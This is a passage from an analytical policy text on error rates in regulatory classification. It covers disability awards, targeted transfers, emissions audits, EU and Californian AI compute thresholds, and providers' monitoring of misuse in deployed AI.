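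The two error rates add up to 0.81, and if they added up to 1, the decisions would carry no information about who was disabled. The agency misclassified 32% of applicants, whereas approving every applicant would have misclassified only the 27% who were not disabled. But many more people who could work would apply if approval were automatic, so the lower error rate doesn't make it a good policy.

### Who is right about a person's health?

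The survey answers might be wrong too. Benitez-Silva and colleagues therefore also treated true disability as unobserved, and the award and the survey answer as two noisy signals of it. After controlling for measured health and other characteristics, they found a correlation of only 0.12 between the unexplained parts of the two signals. The data cannot show which signal is noisier, so the researchers tried several assumptions. The last column here combines their error rates with the share of applicants who received awards.

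| Assumption | Awards to people who are not disabled | Rejected applicants who are disabled | All applicants misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers are correct | 22% | 59% | 32% |
| Both signals are equally accurate | 22% | 60% | 32% |
| The agency is more accurate | 19% | 57% | 30% |
| The agency is much more accurate | 16% | 52% | 26% |

A defender of the agency could even define disability as whatever the agency finally decides, which would make its error rate zero. Benitez-Silva and colleagues reject this definition because officials can't observe everything that determines whether someone can work, such as motivation. Their argument is persuasive, but it isn't based on the data.

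They also assume that applicants and the agency apply the same standard of disability on average, an assumption their earlier statistical tests did not reject. Their estimates therefore measure how inconsistently the agency applies its standard, but cannot show whether the standard is too strict or too lenient.

The sample also included only 104 rejected applicants, so by chance alone the 59% figure could be anywhere between about 49% and 68%. But a 1969 study by the sociologist Saad Nagi, in which teams of experts examined applicants independently, found that 19% of awards and 48% of rejections were wrong. Two such different methods gave similar results, so the true error rates are unlikely to have been low.

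### What appeals and formulas changed

In a slightly larger sample from the same survey, the agency at first rejected nearly 40% of disabled applicants. After appeals, 17.5% were still rejected. Among rejected applicants, 73% of those with disabilities appealed, compared with 47% of the others, and judges accepted most of the cases they heard.

With appeals, the share of awards that were wrong stayed at about 23%, but the chance that an applicant who could work would receive benefits rose from just under half to 62%. Benitez-Silva and colleagues conclude that appeals reduced wrongful rejections without increasing wrongful awards, but the claim about awards is true only of the first measure. Stern's version with appeals assumes that every wrongly classified unskilled worker wins and nobody else gains, which is too optimistic for this programme.

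Delay helps separate applicants who can work from those who cannot, because those who can work give up more by waiting. A judge's decision took 308 days on average in 2001. But disabled people also have to live without the benefit while they wait.

Benitez-Silva and colleagues then tested whether a formula could replace officials' judgement. It predicted disability from more than 40 facts about each person, such as hospital stays and difficulty climbing stairs. With the number of awards unchanged, the share of rejected applicants who were disabled fell from 54% to 39%, and the share of awards that were wrong fell from 26% to 21%. These gains may be overstated because the formula was fitted to only 232 applicants. A formula fitted to 11,098 survey respondents, most of whom had never applied, did no better than the agency's final decisions. Applicants would also have a reason to misstate the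 facts used in such a formula, so the researchers proposed that government doctors record them.

### Unemployment benefits during the pandemic

Screening can get worse quickly when a government expands a programme in an emergency. In *Social Insurance with Imperfect Eligibility Screening*, Isen, Kuka and Stuart (2026) used tax records and benefit rules to look for anomalous unemployment payments in the United States in 2020 and 2021. They found $214 billion in potentially improper payments, concentrated in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary programme for self-employed people and others outside the ordinary system.

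Federal and state authorities could have detected about half of this beforehand if they had shared data better. The amounts also varied widely by place, and comparisons across state borders show that this was partly because of states' own policy decisions. A programme's error rate thus depends partly on how hard the authorities try, so a regulator should not treat it as a fixed fact about the population.

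The $214 billion is not a classification error rate, because an anomaly in tax records can have an innocent explanation and a fraudulent claim that matches the records would escape notice. The total also leaves out people who were entitled to benefits but never received them.

Isen and colleagues simulated replacing the temporary programme with lump-sum payments to people with low incomes. They found that these payments would have insured people better against lost income and cost less to administer. They also modelled the choice between automatic benefits and benefits that people must apply for. Requiring applications normally improves targeting because people who don't qualify stay away, as in Slack and Ulph's model with full enforcement. But it can make targeting worse if ineligible applicants can pass the screen.

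Suppose that in a hypothetical population of 1,000, 100 people have lost their income and 80 of them apply for help. If the screen stops everyone else, all the money goes to people who need it. If 200 ineligible people also get through, only 80 of the 280 payments (29%) go to people in need. An automatic payment based on tax records might reach 70 of the people in need and 100 others, so 41% of payments would be well targeted. Each payment could also be about 65% larger, because the same budget would be split among 170 people instead of 280.

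In Isen and colleagues' model, fitted to unemployment insurance in 2020, a shift towards automatic payments raised social welfare. Checks were weak and need rose suddenly that year, so the result may not hold in normal times.

### Paying the poor or paying everyone

A government with no usable income records might avoid classification and pay everyone the same. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, compared this with targeted payments, using surveys of 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They fitted a proxy means test to half of the households in each country and tested it on the other half, which avoids the problem with the disability formula. The predictions explained 53% to 66% of the variation in consumption.

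If the government raises the eligibility cutoff, it reaches more poor households but also pays more households that it does not intend to help. To reach 80% of the households it wants to help, it must also pay between 22% and 31% of the others. With a fixed budget, each additional recipient also makes everyone's payment smaller.

To find the best cutoff, Hanna and Olken added up the utility of all households:

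U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Here yᵢ is household i's income per person before the transfer, bᵢ is the benefit per person, and a higher ρ gives more weight to the poor. They set ρ at 3, so a little extra money counts eight times as much for one household as for another with twice its income.

The best programme in Indonesia paid 19% of the population, although about 33% of households were in the target group. It excluded 58% of that group and paid 7% of the other households. Peru's best programme paid 18% of the population, excluding 52% of the target group and paying 6% of the other households. Both were better than paying everyone. On the same budget, a programme that pays 19% of people can give each of them about five times as much as a universal one, and the households it reaches are mostly the poorest.

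A high false negative rate can therefore be a deliberate choice. The government could exclude fewer households by raising the cutoff, but that would take money from poorer households. The ranking did not change when Hanna and Olken set ρ at 1 or 5. Administering the targeting cost only 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

Their model leaves out some arguments for universal payments. Voters may support a larger budget if everybody benefits. Household incomes also change between surveys, so actual errors are probably higher than the simulated ones. Similar households also often receive different treatment. At cutoffs where 30% to 40% of non-target households get money, a household is treated differently from others with almost the same income about 30% of the time in Indonesia and 20% in Peru.

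More accurate targeting can give families a stronger reason not to earn more. If a formula identified the poor perfectly, a family would lose the whole benefit as soon as its income crossed the cutoff. With errors, the chance of receiving the benefit falls gradually as income rises. When Hanna and Olken doubled the noise in the formulas, the implied tax on earnings fell for poor households and rose somewhat for those in the middle.

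### Comparing these errors with break-even rates

The estimates can now be compared with the theoretical rates. The overall error for Indonesia and Peru is calculated from the size of each target group.

| | Wrongly included (α) | Wrongly excluded (β) | All misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disability awards, if survey answers are correct | 59% | 22% | 32% of applicants |
| Indonesia, best cutoff | 7% | 58% | 24% of households |
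| Peru, best cutoff | 6% | 52% | 19% of households |

All three overall rates are well above the 8.7% break-even rate in Stern's base run, but below the 39.3% rate for a government that cares little about inequality. Hanna and Olken's ρ gives a person with half another's resources the same extra weight as Stern's run with a break-even rate of only 6.5%. Yet they find that targeting does better with errors of 19% and 24%.

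The results don't conflict, because Stern's 6.5% comes from a comparison with an income tax, whereas Hanna and Olken compare targeting with an equal payment to everyone. In Stern's model, too, classification beats equal payments at any error rate below 50%.

The error rate also depends on whom we count. Only 4.1% of the people in the disability survey had applied for benefits, so mistakes about 32% of applicants affect about 1.3% of everyone surveyed. Another 3.3% said they were disabled but had not applied, many because they were not entitled to benefits. Even if all of them count as errors, the total is below 5%. The programme's error rate is therefore far above Stern's 8.7% among applicants but well below it among everyone surveyed. Stern's figure is for a population split equally between two groups, all of whom the office must classify.

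Hanna and Olken avoid the problem by calculating welfare under both policies for the same households.

### How well a trait predicts harm

Many harms vary by degree, so the share of products misclassified describes them poorly. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for such harms, R² can measure how much of the possible welfare gain a policy captures. R² here is the share of the variation in harm across products that is explained by a formula based on the traits the policy taxes.

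A simple case explains why this works. Suppose each unit of product j does harm e_j and carries a tax t_j. If the tax is wrong by some amount, people buy too many or too few units. The number of units affected is proportional to the mistake, and so is the average loss on each of them. The total loss is therefore proportional to the square of the mistake:

loss = ½ s Σ (e_j − t_j)²

where s measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the regulator must base the tax on a trait, the best it can do is to make the sum of squared mistakes as small as possible, and an ordinary regression does exactly that. Without any trait to go on, it would charge every product the average harm. So the share of the gain from perfect taxes, compared with the best uniform tax, is

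1 − (squared mistakes with the trait) / (squared mistakes with a uniform tax) = R²

Cars make a good example because their lifetime emissions depend on both their fuel economy and how far people drive them. This example uses four invented models, sold in equal numbers, whose fuel does $0.40 of damage per litre.

| Model | Fuel per 100 km | Lifetime distance | Lifetime harm | Best tax based on fuel economy |
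|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 litres | 100,000 km | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| B | 5 litres | 300,000 km | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| C | 10 litres | 100,000 km | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| D | 10 litres | 300,000 km | $12,000 | $8,000 |

The best uniform tax is $6,000. Basing the tax on fuel economy reduces the sum of squared mistakes from 56 million to 40 million, so R² is 0.29. Even a regulator that measured fuel economy perfectly would capture only 29% of the additional gain, because it would overcharge the short-lived cars and undercharge the long-lived ones. A tax of $0.40 per litre of fuel would capture all of that gain, and nobody would have to predict how long a car will last.

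The same reasoning applies to a regulator that sorts actors into two groups and charges each group its average harm. When the groups are the same size and both have error rate δ, R² is (1 − 2δ)². Classification then captures 64% of the gain with 10% errors, 36% with 20% errors, and 16% with 30% errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, where only a tenth were risky, classification with 10% errors captures 39% of the gain. Parsons's tag for disabled workers similarly lost its value as errors rose.

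The shortcut assumes that buyers of every product respond equally to price and that a tax on one product does not affect sales of another. Real markets may not meet these conditions. If buyers respond most where the trait predicts harm least accurately, R² overstates what the policy achieves. A policy with a low R² can still be useful, because R² leaves out whatever the uniform tax already achieves.

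### Finding leaks at gas wells

Oil and gas wells leak methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and a regulator cannot afford a continuous monitor on each one. It can audit a few wells and charge for any leak it finds, but the charge is limited in practice because courts restrict punitive damages and firms can go bankrupt.

In *Essays on Energy and Environmental Economics*, Dunkle Werner (2021) simulated such a policy in a chapter written with Wenfeng Qiu. They mainly used aircraft measurements of about 15,000 well sites in California, New Mexico and Colorado. In each simulation, the regulator could audit 1% of wells and charge a moderate penalty. Emissions are in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the last column compares each policy with an ideal charge on every leak.

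| How the regulator chooses wells | Average expected fee per ton | Fall in emissions per well each year | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $0.15 | 34.5 tons | 3.4% |
| By traits of the well | $0.15 | 55.5 tons | 5.4% |
| By leaks detected remotely | $8.34 | 683 tons | 62.3% |

Large leaks are rare and hard to predict, so most random audits find nothing and owners face little threat of a fee. Choosing which wells to audit by their traits helps only slightly. When inspectors use sensor data to target wells that are already leaking, the same number of audits makes the expected fee more than 50 times as high, even though the simulated satellites detect only the largest leaks.

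In the published version, Dunkle Werner and Qiu (2025), in *Information Matters*, put the gain at 0.3% of what is possible for random audits and 16% for audits directed by remote sensing. Both versions strongly favour measured leaks. But the estimate for remote sensing fell from 62% in the earlier version to 16%, a difference that would matter to a regulator deciding whether to pay for satellite data.

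One weakness of the 2021 version is that no US state or federal authority was charging for methane at the time, so nobody had seen how owners would respond to a charge. The researchers inferred the cost of preventing leaks from the precautions owners already took to avoid losing gas they could sell. That gas is worth less than a tenth of the damage it does when it leaks. The model therefore predicts owners' response to a strong incentive from their behaviour under a much weaker one.

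### When people change the trait

All of these calculations take the trait as given, but a rule can change it. Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars. The target falls in steps, so a small increase in weight can move a car into an easier class. Suppose cars under 1,200 kilograms must travel 16 kilometres per litre and all others only 13. A car that weighs 1,190 kilograms and achieves 14 fails. If its maker adds 10 kilograms, it passes, although it now burns slightly more fuel.

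Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, tested for this response by checking whether cars cluster at the weights where the target drops. Without the rule, manufacturers would have no reason to make many models weigh just enough to qualify for an easier target. Ito and Sallee found clear clustering and concluded that the policy had made cars heavier. Their working paper describes "large distortions to vehicle weight".

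A regulator may still have a reason to consider weight, because it is harder to make a heavy car meet any given target, and a uniform standard would put most of the burden on the makers of heavy cars. Ito and Sallee's model includes the potential benefits of considering weight as well as the cost of the distortion. A target that changed smoothly with weight would remove the sudden reward for adding a few kilograms, but it would still reward weight.

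Households respond to cutoffs too. Hanna and Olken describe research by Camacho and Conover, which found that reported scores on Colombia's national poverty test bunched just below the eligibility line as people learned the formula. For this reason, governments often keep such formulas secret and change them every few years, which makes it hard for a rejected family to check whether the decision was correct.

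Better checks can help when people misreport a trait, but they would not have helped in Japan, where the cars really were heavier. The theory of tags needs to distinguish changing a trait from lying about it. Britain had the same difficulty with its window tax, which lasted from 1696 to 1851. Officials could easily count the windows, but builders put up houses with very few of them, which left the occupants with little light and poor ventilation.

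## Compute thresholds as a way of classifying AI models

Training compute is fairly easy to measure. A compute threshold classifies every model above it as risky and every model below it as safe. The European Union and California both have compute thresholds in law, and California's is ten times higher.

### The European line and its two corrections

The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. The chapter's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European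 Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed other parts of the Act that month but did not change the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

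Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that its model will cross it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, this duty can arise before training is complete. When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It bears the burden of proof, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider's argument must rest on the model's capabilities.

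*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a provider that notifies before training has no model to test. Such a provider can do little more than compare its design with existing models.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of all models in the class.

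The AI Act relies on providers' arguments to correct false positives and on designation to correct false negatives. The first is likely to work better, because a provider with a harmless model above the line has a strong reason to argue, while one with a dangerous model below it has no reason to draw attention to it. In Stern's version with appeals, the people who suffered the more harmful error were also the ones who appealed. If a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary evaluation, correcting the more harmful error under the AI Act depends, by contrast, on officials or scientists noticing it.

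### A higher line and a revenue test in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold. It required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on returning to office. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also describes SB 1047, a California bill that included a compute threshold. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

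California then adopted a narrower law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its fullest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

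Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold means that the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both. This reduces false positives among small firms, but a small firm with a dangerous model becomes a false negative. Shavell's work on liability suggests that, for very large harms, avoiding those false positives isn't worth the added false negatives, because firms with few assets have the least to lose from a lawsuit.

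Few small firms can afford to train such a model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, which implies about $70 million for 10^26. But a start-up can raise that much from investors before it has any revenue, so the revenue test could exempt a developer that the compute test would cover.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the case for compute thresholds when the European and American ones were new. They argued that developers know training compute early, a point Bommasani and colleagues later stressed, and that outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute rises with the cost of training, a threshold spares academics and small firms. A developer that cuts compute to escape the rule will also usually get a weaker model.

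More direct measures of the danger, such as tests of a model's capabilities, are available later than compute measurements. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted officials to use the compute threshold to choose which models to examine, not to decide which safeguards those models ultimately need.

One of the two standard ways to count the operations used in training is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they reach in practice. Heim and Koessler give the example of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 such chips would take about 13 weeks to perform 10^25 operations.

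The second method needs only the design of the model:

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) that are active at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report that a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6% more.

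Across 231 language models, those with more training compute made smaller errors in predicting text. Training compute also helps to predict average scores over many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but Erben and colleagues find that it does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Early versions could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, and that the underlying improvement is smooth. Either way, the example shows a weakness in using training compute to predict danger. Helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is a specific task, and a high average score only partly indicates whether a model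 can do it.

The 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which Heim co-wrote, is more cautious than his earlier paper. They find that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on later stages of training and on longer computation when a model answers. They still consider training compute the best available proxy before deployment, because the alternatives do worse on the other requirements.

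### What would count as a mistake

A false positive is a model above the compute threshold that poses no systemic risk, and a false negative is a model below it that does. To measure α and β, somebody would have to judge the risk of models on both sides of the threshold without looking at their compute, just as the survey in Indonesia measured household consumption separately from the official formula. An authority that examines only models above the threshold can find false positives, but it will not learn how many dangerous models it has missed.

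Because the EU AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, a true positive can become a false positive even if the model itself doesn't change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses data in which the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued for three years, the largest model of 2026 would have used between 64 and 125 times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, but Gemini Ultra would still be at about five times the EU threshold.

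Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 because the current one covers previous-generation models that they think probably pose no systemic risk. But they concede that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood".

They also suggest that thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. According to Kumar and Manning, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. By this standard, roughly one to two thirds of the flagged models were false positives, even if all the most advanced models were above the threshold. But the suggested number depends partly on how many models officials have time to examine, so some of the others may still be dangerous.

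These are shares of the flagged models. α is the share of harmless models that are flagged, and it would be much smaller. If there were 10,000 harmless models in the world and the law flagged 150 of them, α would be 1.5%, even though nearly all the flagged models might be harmless. As with the disability applicants, the error rate depends heavily on which cases we count. The loss formula avoids this problem because it depends on the number of false positives and the loss from each one.

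DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, may be a false negative. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European threshold. Roughly a fifth of the compute for R1, the reasoning model built on V3, went to later training, which would bring its total to about 4.1 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues cite both models as evidence that developers can reach a given capability with less compute than before. These cases show that strong models can fall below the threshold, but they don't establish that either model posed a systemic risk.

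The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that such cases undermine the whole approach, since smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate a small model directly, so the threshold only needs to identify the largest ones. It does that almost perfectly because it measures size, but this doesn't show that the largest models are also the most dangerous. For dangerous small models, the reply works only if the Commission uses its power to designate them.

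### How the line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, through better data, designs and training methods. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at first will take

10^25 / g^t

after t years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, so g is about 2.5. In a 2024 paper on language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves every eight months or so, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. That puts g anywhere between 1.8 and 5.3. The EU's institutions agreed on the Act in December 2023, so the last column here corresponds roughly to the end of 2026.

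| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2.5-fold (every 9 months) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5.3-fold (every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest rate, after three years a model needs only a sixth of the threshold compute to do what once took the full amount. At the fastest rate, it needs less than a two-hundredth. Erben and colleagues explain that the range is so wide because testing an algorithm at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

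If the law is meant to cover models above a fixed level of capability, this drift creates false negatives, and the Commission should lower the threshold. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models, growth in training runs creates false positives, and the Commission should raise the threshold. The Act's definition suggests the second aim. But a capability that was dangerous in 2023 remains dangerous after better models appear, unless society has learned to defend against it. Erben and colleagues list such adaptation and officials' limited time among the reasons for raising the threshold. They would lower it only as a last resort, because doing so would also bring in many old models.

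The Commission can change the threshold. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among the year's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

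Updating a compute threshold too slowly causes problems, but so does changing it often. Training a large model typically takes two to six months, and developers want to know beforehand which rules will apply. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the threshold twice a year and publishing guidance on how it is likely to change.

Regulators could also set the threshold relative to the largest training run, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but developers would find it harder to plan. A leading company could also change the threshold for all its competitors by choosing what to disclose about its own training.

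### How many models will be above the line

Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models above fixed thresholds. They first projected the total computation for AI, using a median growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

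| | April 2025, estimated count | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The median forecast implies that the number of models above 10^25 will grow by about 60% a year and the number above 10^26 by about 170%. Raising the European threshold tenfold in April 2025 would have removed 28 of the 30 models above it. Doing so at the end of 2028 would remove only about half of the forecast 165. Raising the threshold once would therefore help for a while, but the Commission would soon face the same problem.

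The forecast's intervals may not capture all of its uncertainty. The forecast relies on a database of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones, so its medians are more likely to be too low than too high. It may also count some models that the AI Act does not cover, such as those available only in China and perhaps those that only generate images. It does not include firms that modify someone else's model, although they may acquire duties of their own.

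A separate projection by Erben and colleagues shows how uncertain even near-term forecasts were. Across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, their intervals for the number of models above 10^25 ranged from 25 to 2,007. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months, which is compatible with Kumar and Manning's forecast but too vague to confirm it.

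As more models enter the class, the kind of firm it covers can also change. The price of a given amount of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, according to Erben and colleagues, so a training run that costs $7 million would cost about $3.8 million two years later. A fixed threshold therefore gradually reaches developers with smaller budgets, although one of the original arguments for using compute thresholds was that they would spare such developers.

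### Who counts the operations

Developers supply the compute figures that determine how their models are classified. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a provider's notification must include its compute estimate and the method used to produce it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the former American order and Britain's voluntary system all rely on self-reported figures. None of them set up an independent technical check that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

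Honest mistakes in counting compute can misclassify only models near the threshold. The two ways of counting can differ by up to a factor of two, but a model at 10^24 or 10^27 will still be on the correct side of the European threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, so a factor-of-two error changes when those runs cross the threshold by about six months.

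Deliberate misreporting is harder to rule out. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both calculations and investigating when they differ by more than a factor of ten, or when a model performs unusually well for its reported compute. Officials could also compare the figures with the electricity used in training. But all these checks rely at least partly on information from the developer, who could falsify it consistently. Cloud companies have independent records of how many chips each customer used, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers use their own.

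Technical monitoring may eventually help. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide their activity. Chips with secure built-in counters would be more reliable, but by one estimate they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

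For now, the Commission can demand documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests to providers on 29 August 2026, covering model safety and security, monitoring after release, copyright and training data. The Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model's training compute, training time and energy use, so officials could ask for the raw figures behind a suspicious estimate.

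### What goes into the count

Even an honest developer needs to know which computation to count. After pre-training, the main training run, developers improve a model with further examples, human feedback and practice on problems. Heim and Koessler wanted to exclude this post-training because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. They also thought developers repeat it too often for re-measuring compute each time to be practical.

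Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the model's parameters, including post-training. DeepSeek used a large share of R1's computation for post-training, which was one sign that the balance between pre-training and post-training was changing. Recital 111, an introductory passage of the AI Act, goes further and also mentions computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model.

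These definitions can put the same model on different sides of the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10^24 on post-training and 1.5 × 10^24 on generating reusable synthetic data. The total is 8 × 10^24 under Heim and Koessler's definition and 9 × 10^24 under Erben and colleagues' definition, both below the threshold. Under recital 111, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

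Any definition also gives developers a reason to prefer methods it leaves out, much as Japan's fuel-economy targets gave carmakers a reason to make cars heavier. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against exempting particular techniques, even those meant to improve safety, since these can also make a model more capable.

Even a total that includes post-training compute is a poor guide to capability when small amounts of that compute have large effects. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a developer pre-trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then makes an improvement worth a tenfold increase, the result will be comparable to a model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But if that improvement took 1% as much compute as pre-training, the official total would be only 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP.

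### Computation after release

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer, for example by working through a problem in steps or by producing several answers and choosing the best. OpenAI's o1 was an early commercial example. A model's performance can now vary considerably with how much computation its user pays for, but its training compute is a single figure that doesn't reflect this variation. A model below the training compute threshold might match a larger one on a difficult task if it computes for long enough.

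Erben and colleagues exclude this computation from the threshold because it happens after the developer has finished training, often in other firms' products. The computation does count when developers use the same techniques during training. Some new methods therefore improve a model's performance without raising its official total.

The Commission can designate a model that becomes dangerous in this way, and it can consider factors other than capability. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal, from a study for the Joint Research Centre, to treat a model's number of users as a sign of systemic risk. The Commission could then designate a small model with a very large audience, but only once people were already using it.

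## Monitoring how deployed AI is used

A provider can count its users as soon as it releases a system, and European law already bases some duties on that number. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT had reached that number when the European Commission designated it under the Act on 31 August. OpenAI then had four months to meet extra obligations, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the decision to affect the companies' products and the EU's own rules.

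A threshold of 45 million users counts even people who only ask for recipes, so it sorts services by size, much as a compute threshold sorts models. A regulator who wants to act on outcomes has to measure something other than the number of users.

### From volume to harm

After an AI system is released, officials could measure how much people use it, what they use it for, how often they try to misuse it, and how much harm results. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, and a few of them want help with email fraud.

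| Measure | Invented monthly figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of use | 10 million conversations | What the conversations were for |
| Kinds of use | 300,000 conversations about business emails | Which of the emails were fraudulent |
| Attempted misuse | 100 requests for help with fraud | Whether the help worked and anyone lost money |
| Realised harm | $60,000 taken from 12 victims | Frauds that nobody noticed or linked to the chatbot |

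Only realised harm is strictly an outcome, like the emissions metered at a Swedish boiler. The other three are proxies, but they are closer to the harm than training compute, which stays the same whether a model has no users or a billion.

Measurement gets harder further down the table. A provider can count conversations exactly, but it needs software that identifies each one's subject to sort them by kind. To identify misuse, it also has to judge intent, because a question about a poison might come from a novelist or from someone planning to poison a person. Evidence of harm is often in records the provider never sees, such as a bank's.

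Most usage monitoring looks for attempted misuse, so it is also a form of classification, with its own false positives and false negatives. It classifies conversations and accounts instead of models.

### How providers look for misuse

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that label text as acceptable or suspicious. The AI developer Anthropic builds them from its own Claude models. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of violation. The company also uses hashes, which work like fingerprints for files, to compare uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

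The response to a flag depends on how serious the case looks. For biological risks, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a system that blocks the answer and starts an automated review. Human reviewers then examine the case if necessary, and OpenAI may suspend the account.

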